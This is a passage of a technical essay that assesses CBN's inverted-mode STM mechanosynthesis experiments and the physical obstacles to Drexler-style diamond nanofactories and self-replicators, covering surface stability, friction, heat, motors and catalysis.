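The simulations predict this transfer, but bond energies alone would not. The calculated energies are 5.20 eV for the bond that has to break and 5.14 eV for the new bond to silicon, so on these figures the tool would be slightly more likely to take its carbon away again. In practice, the intended bond broke nearly every time. The first calculated energies for dimer tools on diamond also suggested that the tool would keep its carbon. The silicon result suggests that such energies are a poor predictor of what happens during a pull, but it does not show that the diamond tools would work.

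Cowie's team went on to build a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps, each of which started from the product of the one before:

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

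The last two steps form bonds between carbon atoms, as any machine for building diamond would have to do. Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing the pattern without a mistake. These rates don't include preparing the site or finding a suitable molecule, so the complete procedure would fail more often.

In 9 of the 351 attempts, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a nearby site, which was the most common identifiable failure. The final step also produced the same wrong structure more than once. Cowie's team suggests that the tool may have bonded to the neighbouring finished chain, or that the new chain may have fallen against it. Either way, a crowded workpiece seems to make unwanted reactions more likely, which is a mild version of what Smalley predicted. However, the sample is small, and some of the drop to 84 per cent could be chance.

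The team's largest pattern was an X of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. The pairs are bonded to the silicon but not to one another, so the longest continuous piece of carbon in any of the experiments is four atoms.

An STM does not identify elements directly, so the team inferred what it had made by comparing its images with simulated ones, tracking changes in the tool, and ruling out other arrangements. The case for the single carbon pair is strong, and rests partly on experiments that made the same structure from acetylene, although CBN's researchers also did those and have not yet published them. The four-carbon chain is less certain, because nobody has reported it before and the simulated image contains a feature that the real one lacks. The team attributes the difference to limited resolution.

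### Changing the tool to change the reaction

CBN also tried the same tool on bare silicon, without hydrogen or prepared sites. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, report that it left carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts (54 per cent). In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. The carbon pairs it left settled into one of three arrangements, and operators could not reliably choose which. This limited planned sequences to about five steps.

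The difference from the 93 per cent on the prepared surface is even greater than it looks, because the lower figure includes carbon left in any arrangement, while the higher one includes only the intended arrangement. The tool was the same, so most of the control in the May experiments came from preparing the site.

Blue and colleagues then designed a tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly (5.49 eV instead of 5.21), so that the silicon atom would detach first. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and never left carbon behind.

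Blue and colleagues call this perfect selectivity and credit the exchange of a single atom. Both claims are slightly too strong. A tool that failed 3 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding 100 times in a row. The new tool also had shorter legs, which reduced the number of ways it could attach to the surface. The stronger bond plausibly explains most of the improvement, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the shorter legs.

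With this tool, the company removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence to make an L-shaped hole. In a separate case, an attempt dislodged a second silicon atom, which stayed on the surface until the operators removed it with another tool. This is a simple example of the kind of repair a factory would need.

The holes did not always keep the shape the operators gave them. After the operators removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, nearby atoms spontaneously formed a new dimer across the trough, even at 4 kelvin. Anyone designing such a structure has to work out where the atoms will settle once the tool is withdrawn.

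### Peer review and replication

All three preprints come from CBN, which holds patents on the method and hopes to sell products based on it. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company paid for the work. Freitas and Merkle co-authored all three, so the experiments are not an independent test of their ideas. Blue and colleagues treat their underlying data as the company's intellectual property, but academics can ask for access.

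CBN has submitted the December paper for peer review. In a June talk at a Canadian physics congress, *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*, Thanabalasingam (2026) referred to "recently published work", but this may mean only the preprint. In a July article on the technology site Hackaday, *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, Posch (2026) still described the May study as pre-publication. Blue and colleagues say they used Microsoft's Copilot to simulate reviewers' comments, which may have improved the text but does not verify the results.

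No other laboratory appears to have repeated the experiments, so the success rates depend on one company's interpretation of its own images. There is no particular reason to distrust the results, and the papers report missed targets, broken molecules and unexplained images along with the successes. The December paper describes how to make the chip and refers to a patent for synthesizing the molecule, so a well-equipped group could try to repeat the work.

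AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported in September that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed an AI system for manipulating individual molecules. Such a system might eventually replace some of the slow manual work in experiments like CBN's, but it does not test CBN's chemistry.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers after the experiments

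If the results hold up, Smalley was wrong to claim that every atom near a reaction site needs its own manipulator. CBN used one molecule, moved it along a single line, and obtained the intended product more than 90% of the time. The neighbouring atoms didn't need manipulators because their bonds held them in place, as Drexler had argued. The reactions also took place in a vacuum, without the liquid that Smalley considered necessary.

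The sticky-fingers problem is real, but designers can overcome it in at least some cases. On bare silicon, in a large share of attempts, the carbon stayed on the tool and the tool also pulled off a silicon atom. On a prepared site, the tool usually released the carbon. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics publication, concludes that the two problems "have proved to be design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions" in these limited systems. The evidence supports that conclusion, although cryonicists have an interest in machines that could repair frozen tissue.

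Smalley's prediction of "a very, very short list" of workable reactions has fared better so far. CBN's list has four reactions: removing hydrogen from silicon, removing silicon from silicon, adding a carbon pair to silicon, and adding a carbon pair to another carbon pair. Biostasis reports that the company's next experiments involve carbon pairs that carry hydrogen. These are harder to place because their two ends differ, so the tool has to control their orientation. The list could grow quickly, and building diamond may need only nine tools, but none of the four reactions adds an atom to a diamond crystal.

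### From four reactions to a machine

These experiments rely heavily on low temperature. At 4 kelvin, kT is 75 times smaller than at room temperature, so thermal motion displaces a tool about nine times less. Structures that would fall apart at room temperature can also last a long time. Cowie's carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks. At 4 kelvin, an energy barrier of only 0.015 eV would hold an atom for a week, whereas at 300 kelvin it would take about 1.1 eV. The carbon pairs have covalent bonds and may well be much more stable than this minimum, but their survival in the cold does not prove it. The trials at 77 kelvin are a more demanding test, but they covered only the removal of silicon.

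Some steps also use voltage instead of mechanical force. Operators use a voltage to uncap each molecule, and Cowie's team used voltage pulses to expose the sites on the chip. The pulses are easy to replace, since the December experiments exposed such sites by force. Ultraviolet light can uncap the molecules, but it acts on many at once, which would be awkward in a machine full of reactive parts.

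Each molecule makes one transfer, after which the operators move to another. CBN has not reported reloading a used molecule, so a pattern of nine carbon pairs takes at least nine molecules, plus others to inspect the results. The process is also slow, because the operators stop to take a new image after each small increase in depth. In Drexler's designs, the machine would reload and use its tools about a million times a second.

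The apparatus makes none of its own parts. Chemists synthesise the molecules in flasks and evaporate them onto the surface, where they land at random. The chip is made by conventional lithography and etching. CBN has not built a solid block of diamond, a bearing or any other moving part, so the experiments are far from the closure that even a nanofactory would need to copy itself.

Biostasis argues that the cold and the vacuum matter less than they seem to, because a machine does not have to operate in the conditions where it was made. Computer chips, for example, are made in clean rooms and vacuum chambers but work on a desk. This is a good argument for the products of a factory, and a sealed factory could itself run cold. It does not help a free-living replicator, which has to make all its bonds wherever it happens to be. Such a machine would need to maintain inside itself whatever cold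 or vacuum its reactions required, and build the equipment for this into every copy.

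## Whether rigid parts would stay intact and run without overheating

Even if every atom were placed correctly, the parts of a rigid replicator would have to keep their shape while sliding and turning at high speed, and the machine would have to get rid of the resulting heat. Jones raised both problems in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. The problems are connected because atoms rearrange faster in a hotter machine.

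### Surface reconstruction and graphite shells

Each carbon atom inside a diamond bonds to four others. Cutting the crystal leaves the surface atoms with unused bonds, and they usually lower their energy by bonding to one another in a new pattern. This is called surface reconstruction, and it also produces the dimers on the silicon that CBN used in its experiments. Reconstruction matters little in a large object, where almost all the atoms are inside. But a diamond cube 10 nanometres on a side has about 5 per cent of its atoms at the surface, and one 2 nanometres on a side has more than a quarter.

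Jones thinks the proposed machine parts are vulnerable because they are small, oddly shaped and often strained. He points to small clusters of diamond, some of which are most stable with a coat of graphite-like carbon. A carbon atom bonds to four neighbours in diamond but only three in graphite, so the graphite structure suits surface atoms, which lack a neighbour.

He also objects to how designers check their parts. They model a structure in software and assume it is stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is badly distorted. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, describes a typical design made this way, a 2,808-atom bearing by Drexler and Merkle. Their calculations confirmed that its bond lengths, angles and strain energies were reasonable. But such software usually works from a fixed list of bonds, so it cannot show bonds breaking or forming.

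Proponents reply that hydrogen can cap every unused bond. Adamantane, a ten-carbon cage capped all over with hydrogen, melts at about 270°C and crystallises again on cooling without turning into graphite. Even Moriarty accepts the point for flat surfaces. In a comment on Soft Machines, he described hydrogen-capped diamond as "one of the few systems" whose surface keeps the pattern of the bulk crystal and has no unused bonds. He thought Drexler had been wise to concentrate on it.

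Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines*, applied the same idea to a rotary joint of 10,345 atoms, made of a small diamond rotor inside a diamond frame, with hydrogen on every face. They cite quantum-mechanical calculations on nanometre-sized diamonds and predict that the capped faces would not reconstruct. Real nanodiamonds, made with explosives, do have graphite-like patches, but Hogg and colleagues attribute these largely to the explosion and the cleaning that follows. They also cite experiments in which flat, hydrogen-capped diamond was chemically stable in air.

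Jones's evidence is compatible with this reply if his clusters were bare. However, nobody can yet make the joint, and Hogg belongs to the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which promotes the technology. The prediction also covers flat faces on a compact block. When a reader asked Jones whether diamond parts had a maximum size, he said he was unsure, but he expected limits on shapes that differ from simple compact clusters.

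Capping a site with hydrogen cannot protect it while a tool adds carbon to it, because the tool first has to remove the hydrogen. Two nearby exposed sites may then bond to each other, as neighbouring silicon atoms did in CBN's experiments even at 4 kelvin. A designer would have to order the steps so that few sites are exposed at once.

### Strained bonds and metal parts

Bending a sheet of thickness t into a ring of radius R stretches its outer surface by a fraction t/2R. For a diamond sheet 0.4 nanometres thick and a ring 2 nanometres in radius, the stretch is 10 per cent. At this strain, diamond stores about 0.18 eV in each atom. If all the energy stored in one atom lowered the barrier to a rearrangement, the rearrangement would happen about a thousand times sooner at room temperature.

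Working loads are a much smaller problem. According to Rintamaki, Drexler assumed a working stress that would stretch diamond by only 1 per cent. Stored energy rises with the square of the strain, so this load would add less than 0.002 eV per atom. A tightly curved bearing therefore needs more careful study than a straight strut under load.

| Structure | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adamantane | Measurement | Survives melting |
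| Flat diamond with hydrogen caps | Measurement | Stable in air |
| Compact diamond block with hydrogen caps | Quantum calculation | No reconstruction predicted |
| Nanodiamond made with explosives | Measurement | Diamond core, often with graphite-like patches |
| Strongly curved diamond bearing | Modelling with fixed bonds | Strain looks reasonable, rearrangement untested |

Metal parts have a different weakness, which is that they can oxidise. In air, aluminium grows an oxide film a few nanometres thick, which then protects the metal underneath. If the film uses up the outer 2.5 nanometres of metal, a cube a millimetre on a side loses less than 0.002 per cent of its metal, a 10-nanometre cube loses seven-eighths, and a 5-nanometre cube turns entirely to oxide. The part also swells as it oxidises, so a bearing would probably jam before the reaction finished.

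Gold and platinum resist oxidation, but their surface atoms can still move. At room temperature, single atoms on metal surfaces often cross barriers of 0.5 eV or less within microseconds, so sharp gear teeth a few atoms wide would tend to become rounded. A sealed vacuum would keep oxygen away from the metal, but clean metal surfaces stick together when they touch. Silica and sapphire are already oxides and avoid both problems, but they do not conduct electricity. A replicator could therefore use metal safely only in small amounts, behind a seal, and away from moving contacts.

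### How long a machine with a billion weak sites would last

If a machine has n weak sites that each last an average time 1/k, the first one fails after an average of

1/(nk)

At 300 kelvin, a site with a 1.5 eV barrier to failure lasts about 50,000 years on average, so a machine with a billion such sites would lose one about every 26 minutes.

Designers can calculate the barrier they need by turning the formula round. For a machine to run for a time t before its first failure, every site needs a barrier of about

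E = kT ln(νnt)

where k is now Boltzmann's constant and ν is again 10^13 attempts per second. With a billion sites, one year requires 1.76 eV and a century 1.87 eV. A kilogram of diamond has 5 × 10^25 atoms, and keeping all of them in place for a year requires 2.75 eV. Breaking an ordinary carbon–carbon bond takes about 3.6 eV, so sound diamond passes this test easily. The danger comes from unusual sites, such as a strained bond or a missing hydrogen atom, where a rearrangement may have a much lower barrier.

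Strengthening weak sites is more effective than removing them. A designer could extend the billion-site machine's life from 26 minutes to 18 days by eliminating 999 of every 1,000 weak sites or by raising all their barriers by 0.18 eV.

Redundancy could also keep a machine working. Suppose the same machine consists of 1,000 independent units, each with a million weak sites, and a failure disables only the unit where it occurs. Half the units would still work after almost 13 days. A factory that copied itself in an hour could make about 300 copies in that time, so a fast replicator can tolerate weak sites that would ruin a machine built to last for years.

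Spare units help only if the broken ones stop cleanly. Rintamaki reports that Yudkowsky's one criticism of *Nanosystems* was that Drexler assumed failures would happen fast and be easy to detect, whereas some might develop slowly and go unnoticed. A bearing with one displaced atom might keep turning but produce more heat. High barriers also give little protection from radiation, which can deliver far more energy to an atom than it needs to cross any chemical barrier. *Nanosystems* does have sections on surface stability, radiation damage and the lifetimes of components, but a general treatment cannot give the lowest barrier in a particular part. To find that barrier, Jones asks for quantum-mechanical calculations on specific parts, followed by simulations in which bonds can break.

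### How moving parts produce heat

A surface that looks smooth has a bump at every atom. When one surface slides over another, its atoms push against those bumps, stretching and bending the bonds around them. Hogg and colleagues distinguish this force from friction, because the surface can get the energy back as it slides down the other side of the bump. The energy lost to friction stays in the atoms as vibration, which spreads through the solid and becomes heat.

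Jones thinks "friction" may not be the most useful word for machines this small, and prefers to ask how quickly energy leaks from the intended motion into random vibration. He says that some leakage occurs whenever a bond stretches too far for its force to remain proportional to the stretch. Lifshitz (2002), in *Phonon-mediated dissipation in micro- and nano-mechanical systems*, lists four ways in which a vibrating part loses energy:

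- **Thermoelastic damping.** Bending a part warms the compressed side and cools the stretched side, and heat then flows between them.
- **The Akhiezer effect.** Straining a solid disturbs the balance among its thermal vibrations, which turn some of the energy into heat as they recover.
- **The Landau–Rumer effect.** At higher frequencies, the part's motion loses energy through individual collisions with thermal vibrations.
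- **Radiation.** Sound waves carry energy through the mounting into the surroundings.

Designers can reduce the bumps by mismatching the surfaces. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes a 206-atom bearing whose shaft has sixfold symmetry and whose surrounding ring has fourteenfold symmetry. The energy pattern repeats 42 times per turn, because 42 is the smallest number divisible by both 6 and 14. At any angle, some atoms are climbing bumps while others are descending, so most of the forces cancel and the shaft turns easily.

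Speed matters as much as design. If the drag is proportional to speed, turning a shaft through an angle φ in a time t wastes

E = Kφ²/t

where K is the bearing's drag coefficient. Halving the speed halves the heat per turn and quarters the heat per second.

### Drexler's friction estimates against later work

Jones believes that *Nanosystems* greatly underestimates friction. He cites simulations of diamond surfaces sliding over each other, published by Judith Harrison and colleagues in 1992. Where a direct comparison is possible, he says, Drexler's figures are "much too low", though he does not say by how much. Matching diamond faces are close to the worst case for friction, and Jones accepts that friction is likely to be very low between clean diamond surfaces whose crystal patterns do not line up. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against Drexler's general estimates than against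 a bearing with carefully mismatched surfaces.

In ordinary micromachines, friction and sticking often stop the moving parts. Freitas and Merkle reply that conventional manufacturing leaves surfaces that are very rough on the molecular scale. They cite simulations by groups at NASA and Caltech in which molecular gears and pumps kept working at well above their design speeds.

They also cite *Low-Friction Nanoscale Linear Bearing Realized from Multiwall Carbon Nanotubes* (2000), in which Cumings and Zettl pulled the inner tubes out of a nest of carbon nanotubes like the sections of a telescope. When they let go, the weak attraction between the surfaces drew the tubes back in. Repeated sliding caused no wear or fatigue that they could see on the atomic scale. This is good evidence that sticking is avoidable, but the experiment set only upper limits on the friction.

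Simulators' estimates of friction in nanotubes have since differed by as much as eight orders of magnitude. Hogg and colleagues' results are among the more careful ones. Friction in a good bearing takes a long time to slow a rotor noticeably, so they measured how much its rotation fluctuated instead. The collisions that slow a rotor also cause these fluctuations, and a theorem in statistical physics allows the friction to be calculated from them. They first tested the method on nested nanotubes, where it agreed with direct measurement of the slowdown and with an earlier study.

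The nanotubes lost their speed in about 2.4 billionths of a second. The diamond rotary joint, which turns on single chemical bonds and has no sliding surfaces, took about 70 billionths of a second. At the same speed, the joint would waste 1/120 as much energy as the nanotubes.

Hogg and colleagues' nanotube figure allows a rough check on one of Drexler's. *Nanomedicine, Volume IIA* reports his estimate that an unloaded telescoping arm, 100 nanometres long and 30 wide with seven sliding interfaces, would lose about 0.1 trillionths of a watt while extending at a centimetre per second. If every interface were as large as the arm's outer surface and slid as easily as the nanotubes, the loss would be about 75 times smaller, so Drexler's figure is not obviously too low for this arm. The comparison is crude because surfaces inside the arm may slide faster than its tip travels, and the difference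 would disappear if they slid nine times as fast as the tip.

An online critic who had recently reread *Nanosystems* reached a much less favourable conclusion. He thought that nested nanotubes, which ought to be among the best bearings available, have friction orders of magnitude above Drexler's numbers. He also made several points about whole machines:

- Edges can dominate friction in very small devices, and are difficult to calculate.
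- Every surface in a machine that touches another without bonding to it gives vibrations another way to carry off energy.
- Almost any nanoscale part may generate electric charge when it bends, which can change its stiffness for better or worse.
- The Akhiezer effect sets a minimum loss even for a perfect, stiff part.

The last point is a true physical limit. A vibrating part's quality factor, Q, is 2π times the stored energy divided by the energy lost in each cycle. In the Akhiezer regime, Q multiplied by frequency cannot exceed about 10^13 per second for stiff crystals at room temperature. At a million cycles per second, the speed of Drexler's assembly arms, a perfect part could have a Q of ten million and lose less than a millionth of its energy per cycle. At a billion cycles per second, it would lose at least 0.06 per cent. The critic himself called this a high bound, if designers could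 reach it. Real machines would probably lose far more energy at their joints, edges and mountings.

### Heat from a one-kilogram factory

Rintamaki gives the waste heat of Drexler's example factory as 1.1 kilowatts, about as much as a small electric heater. The factory takes an hour to make a kilogram of product, so it releases 4 MJ of heat per kilogram, well below the 100 MJ in Freitas's estimates.

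The factory also produces power by burning the excess hydrogen in its feedstock, which the diamond doesn't need. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* cites Drexler's energy balance, in which this releases 17 MJ per kilogram of product, about 15 MJ of which can do work. Drexler assumes that the mills, rotors and computers waste 3 MJ, leaving 12 MJ to export. A machine that had to get its carbon from carbon dioxide would not have this surplus.

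If the true losses were five times higher, the surplus would vanish. If they were 100 times higher, the factory would waste 300 MJ per kilogram and need about 80 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each kilogram of product. That would be expensive for bricks but acceptable for computer chips.

An operator could also slow the factory down. Suppose that all the waste heat comes from drag proportional to speed, and that the drag is 100 times what Drexler assumed. At a tenth of the intended speed, the factory would still give off 1.1 kilowatts, but it would take ten hours to make a kilogram. To keep the original waste of about 4 MJ per kilogram, it would have to run 100 times slower than intended and take about four days. Both times are far shorter than the year that Davidson and Hadshar allow for the first doubling of robot factories. An error of this size would therefore hardly affect the case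 for an industrial explosion, although it would rule out copying a factory in an hour.

Without cooling, 1.1 kilowatts would warm a kilogram of diamond machinery by about 2 degrees per second. Drexler proposed cooling it with pentane, a light liquid hydrocarbon, carrying small coated ice particles that absorb heat as they melt. Rintamaki's figures imply that a litre of this mixture absorbs 120 kilojoules. The example factory would need about 9 millilitres per second, an easy flow to supply.

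Drexler's most ambitious cooling figure is 100,000 watts from a cubic centimetre, which requires 0.83 litres of coolant per second. Even if the channels left no room for machinery, the coolant would have to flow at more than 8 metres per second. *Nanomedicine, Volume IIA* puts the power density of Drexler's mechanical computer at around a million watts per cubic centimetre, ten times the cooling limit, so its parts would have to run more slowly or be spread through a larger volume.

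Isolated machines have less trouble. A ball of radius R that produces p watts per unit volume, in surroundings with thermal conductivity κ, becomes hotter than those surroundings by

ΔT = pR²/3κ

At a million watts per cubic centimetre, a 100-nanometre machine in water would warm by about a thousandth of a degree. A centimetre-wide ball of the same machinery would warm by millions of degrees, so without internal cooling it would destroy itself almost immediately. Overheating is therefore a problem for factories and dense swarms rather than for a single microscopic replicator.

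### The unfinished electrostatic motor

Most of the proposed machinery needs a motor, and *Nanosystems* describes one that runs on static electricity. Jones compares it to a Van de Graaff generator running in reverse. Electrodes place charge on the rim of a rotor, electric fields pull the charged rim round, and the charge leaves on the other side. He calls the idea ingenious but says Drexler gives only a broad outline.

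The rotor receives its charge through contacts between materials that hold their electrons with different strengths. Drexler did not specify these materials, and Jones expects any metal to have problems with surface stability. The surfaces cannot touch, because metal contacts would stick, so electrons would have to cross a small gap by quantum tunnelling. The current typically falls about tenfold for every extra 0.1 nanometres of gap, so a thermal displacement of 0.02 nanometres would change it by a factor of about 1.6.

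Drexler claimed a power density above 10^15 watts per cubic metre for his motors. Rintamaki notes that this figure neglects electrical resistance and friction. At that density, about 1,000 cubic metres of motors would handle more power than all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Rintamaki does not believe the figure for large machines, but thinks it might hold for a microscopic one. Such motors would overheat if packed together, because even at 99 per cent efficiency they would give off 100 times as much heat as Drexler's cooling system could remove from the same volume.

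For comparison, Freitas cites real electrostatic micromotors about a tenth of a millimetre in radius. By 1999 they had reached power densities of 10,000 to 100,000 watts per cubic metre and lasted for nearly ten million turns. A motor turning a million times a second would make that many turns in about ten seconds.

The factory, however, needs far less than 10^15 watts per cubic metre. If its motors had to supply 1.1 kilowatts, they would all fit into about a cubic centimetre at a millionth of Drexler's power density. Motors like the ones Freitas describes would take up between 11 and 110 litres, so some improvement is necessary. Drexler's small assembler runs on pressure waves and needs no electric motor. Jones objects that nobody has completed the design, but he does not claim that no such motor could work. He asks for a version specified down to the atom and then tested.

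### How heat shortens a machine's life

Jones links friction to stability by arguing that local heating would make every chemical weakness more serious. The table gives the average time before the first rearrangement in a machine with a billion weak sites:

| Barrier | 300 K (27°C) | 350 K (77°C) | 400 K (127°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 eV | 26 minutes | 0.4 seconds | less than a thousandth of a second |
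| 1.75 eV | 290 days | 26 minutes | 1 second |
| 2.0 eV | 13,000 years | 73 days | 26 minutes |
| 2.5 eV | 3 trillion years | 3 million years | 100 years |

The time depends on the barrier divided by the absolute temperature, which is why 26 minutes appears three times. If a machine runs one-third hotter, in kelvin, every barrier has to be one-third higher to keep the same lifetime.

If the coolant stopped, the example factory would warm from 300 to 350 kelvin in less than half a minute. With barriers of 1.75 eV, a machine that would otherwise last most of a year would start losing atoms within an hour. Friction would also rise. Hogg and colleagues found that nanotube drag increases roughly as the 1.5 power of absolute temperature, so a 50-degree rise would increase drag by about 25 per cent. Damage would add to the heat, since other simulations found that defects greatly increase the energy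 lost in nanotube bearings. A factory would need an automatic shutdown, and its designers would need to know how much heat a damaged bearing gives off.

Running the machine cold would make it much more stable, but refrigeration would use up much of the energy saved by reducing drag. At 80 kelvin, Hogg and colleagues' nanotubes had about a sixth of their room-temperature drag. But even an ideal refrigerator uses 2.75 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 80 kelvin to room temperature. Total energy use would therefore fall by about 40 per cent at best, and the inefficiency of a real refrigerator could easily cancel that saving.

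### Limits and design constraints

Some of these obstacles follow from laws of nature. The energy barriers that hold atoms in place are finite, so any machine above absolute zero will eventually lose an atom. Every moving part also turns some energy into heat, which must be removed. But none of these laws sets a minimum failure rate or heat output high enough to stop the example factory from working. On present evidence, the other objections restrict the designer's choices: diamond surfaces need hydrogen caps, tightly curved parts need checking, small metal parts need protection from air, and dense machinery has to run slowly or have coolant flowing through it. Nobody has finished designing the motor, so it can't yet be placed in either group.

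Jones concluded on Soft Machines that Drexler's proposals "do not obviously break physical laws", and that *Nanosystems* contains no obvious error that would quickly invalidate it. Moriarty also said he saw no obvious flaws in its physics. Jones objects that later research has overtaken some of the estimates and that many vital components remain "black boxes". Some proponents have made a similar complaint. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* begins by criticizing earlier proposals, including Drexler's, for giving too little detail for anyone to judge how practical they were.

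Jones thinks the strongest scientific criticism is that the machines would be far harder to build than their supporters believe. He expects the proposal to fail as engineering because its benefits would not justify the difficulties. The online critic was more open to a limited version, and would not have been surprised if machines could outproduce living things by about a hundred times, at least for the kinds of product that life already makes.

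These judgments depend heavily on the operating environment. In reply to an email from Drexler, Jones said he would not exclude that such machines could work at 3 kelvin in an ultra-high vacuum, but he considered ordinary conditions much more interesting, partly because of medicine. At 3 kelvin even very low energy barriers would keep the parts from rearranging, so stability would hardly be a concern. But an ideal refrigerator would use 99 joules to remove each joule of heat. If making a kilogram of machine gave off just 1 MJ, the refrigerator would use 99 MJ, roughly the total energy Freitas allowed for a solar-powered replicator to make a kilogram of itself. A power grid could supply the extra energy to a factory, but a replicator running on sunlight would take about twice as long to make each copy.

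## Catalysts, water and vacuum in a replicator that feeds itself

A factory can buy purified acetylene in a cylinder, but a free-living replicator would have to make its own from carbon dioxide, water, rock or leaves. The equipment for doing this may not be able to work in the same machine as the equipment that builds diamond. An online essay published in 2023 based its chemical case against grey goo on this difficulty.

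### Two incompatible interiors

The essay is about microscopic machines that copy themselves and outperform living things because they work on different principles. Most of its objections fit into one chain:

1. A machine that feeds itself has to pick certain molecules out of a mixture and convert them into exact ingredients. This takes selective catalysts, substances that speed up chosen reactions and survive them unchanged.
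2. A selective catalyst has to change shape, both to grip a molecule and to let a reaction that releases energy drive one that absorbs it.
3. The molecules that can do this are soft and organic. Weak attractions hold them in shape, and most of them work only in water.
4. Adding carbon to diamond at room temperature takes highly reactive intermediates, which would attack soft catalysts and water. It therefore has to happen in a high vacuum.
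5. One machine would need both a wet interior and a vacuum, and would have to pass materials between them.

The essayist concludes that a machine combining a wet interior and a vacuum in one cell would use too much energy to compete with life. Giving up the vacuum does not help, because a wet machine needs enzymes, ribosomes to make them, and a supply of amino acids. Its mechanical arms would be redundant in what is otherwise an ordinary cell, since they would have nothing to do except build more arms.

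Smalley had offered Drexler a similar choice in 2003. Enzyme-like tools would need water, and biology working in water cannot make steel, aluminium or silicon crystals. An assembler that worked without water would depend on a kind of chemistry that, according to Smalley, chemists had failed to find for centuries.

### Can positioning replace a catalyst?

One defender of *Nanosystems* rejected the first step of the argument. The defender argued that the machine does not need catalysts that select particular molecules, because mechanosynthesis puts each reacting group where the blueprint requires it.

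The essayist at first replied only that this did not follow, and later gave a reason. The barrier to a reaction combines an energy cost and an entropy cost:

ΔG = ΔH − TΔS

The enthalpy term, ΔH, is the energy needed to stretch and break bonds. The entropy term, ΔS, is negative because two freely moving molecules have to come together in one particular arrangement. Holding the molecules in position removes most of this entropy loss but leaves ΔH unchanged. Chemists estimate that perfect positioning can speed up a reaction by as much as 100 million times, equivalent to lowering the barrier by about 0.5 eV, but many reactions need a larger reduction.

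A catalyst lowers ΔH by forming temporary bonds with the reacting molecules. A machine could use force instead, but the essayist argues that it would have to bind each molecule tightly, which takes a flexible holder of the right shape, and that such a holder is an enzyme.

CBN's experiments contradict that last step, because its stiff tool is quite unlike an enzyme. But chemists had made the tool molecules beforehand, so the defender is right only about the final assembly of a product. The essayist's objection still applies to everything before it.

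A machine that lives on air and water would have to make acetylene from carbon dioxide and water through a series of reactions, supplying about 13 eV for each molecule. The essay's claim that only organic compounds can control such reactions is too strong. Oil refineries use zeolites, rigid minerals with pores of molecular size, to select molecules by shape. Copper electrodes can turn carbon dioxide into ethylene, although they also produce more than a dozen other substances.

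Many industrial catalysts also need heat, which a microscopic machine cannot easily confine. A hot region of radius r, at ΔT degrees above surroundings of thermal conductivity κ, loses heat at a rate

P = 4πκrΔT

A compartment 20 nanometres in radius, 300 degrees hotter than the water around it, would lose about 45 millionths of a watt. That is over 200,000 times the average sunlight falling on a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across, which receives only about 0.2 billionths of a watt. Vacuum insulation would reduce the loss, but a single silica strut one nanometre square and 50 nanometres long would still conduct about 30 times as much heat as the sunlight supplied.

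A small solar replicator therefore can't reload its dimer tools in a hot compartment, as a factory could. Force might replace heat in these reactions too, but nobody has shown a series of force-driven reactions that turns carbon dioxide into a molecular tool.

### Enzymes without water

Smalley's claim that enzymes need water is false as a general rule. In a reply included in Phoenix's *Molecular Manufacturing Myths*, the writer Patrick Bailey cites an experiment published in 1984 by Alexander Klibanov and his student Alex Zaks. They put a fat-splitting enzyme from pig pancreas into an almost dry organic liquid, where it survived for hours at 100°C and still catalysed reactions.

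The experiment is weaker support for a self-sufficient machine than it may seem. Enzymes usually work far more slowly in dry liquids than in water, partly because they become stiffer, which supports the essayist's view that they need to flex. The experiment also used an enzyme that a pig had made in water, and a self-sufficient machine would have to make its own.

The essayist gives several other reasons for preferring water. It dissolves ions better than any other liquid, it can donate and accept hydrogen during reactions, and it is easy to find. Proteins keep their shape largely because their oily parts turn away from it. Cells also build many of their large molecules with bonds that release water when they form and consume it when they break, so the cell can take those molecules apart again. These are good reasons for life and for a designer of soft machines to use water, but they do not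 show that every possible catalyst needs it.

Defenders proposed catalysts in which covalent bonds provide most of the structure and a few single bonds serve as hinges. Parts of a molecule can rotate around a single bond, so the essayist was wrong to answer that a molecule held together only by covalent bonds could not change shape. The joint that Hogg and colleagues simulated turns this way. A rigid clamp that a motor opens and closes also changes shape, without relying on the weak attractions that hold proteins together and give way when heated.

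Stronger attractions could also help. The essayist notes that some organisms grow at 100°C but argues that none could at 200°C. If the strength a molecule needs rises in proportion to absolute temperature, surviving at 200°C rather than 100°C requires attractions about 27 per cent stronger. One defender suggested doubling them, which would be more than enough. But nobody has designed a hinged covalent catalyst that converts carbon dioxide, as enzymes already do.

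### Diamond in water

Reactive intermediates are a better reason for keeping diamond and water apart. Chemists can make small molecules with diamond's structure at ordinary temperatures, but the essayist points out that the reactions involve charged carbon atoms or carbon atoms with unpaired electrons, which would destroy any enzyme nearby.

Yudkowsky has suggested that a set of enzymes that make diamond might be physically possible, and that evolution may have missed it because several changes would have to happen together. The blog post *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* calls this "very wrong". A defender of this wet approach proposed a reaction in which a small molecule with two hydroxyl groups joins a hydrogen-capped diamond surface. The hydroxyl groups would combine with two of the surface's hydrogen atoms and leave as water, and a new carbon atom would take the place of those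 hydrogens.

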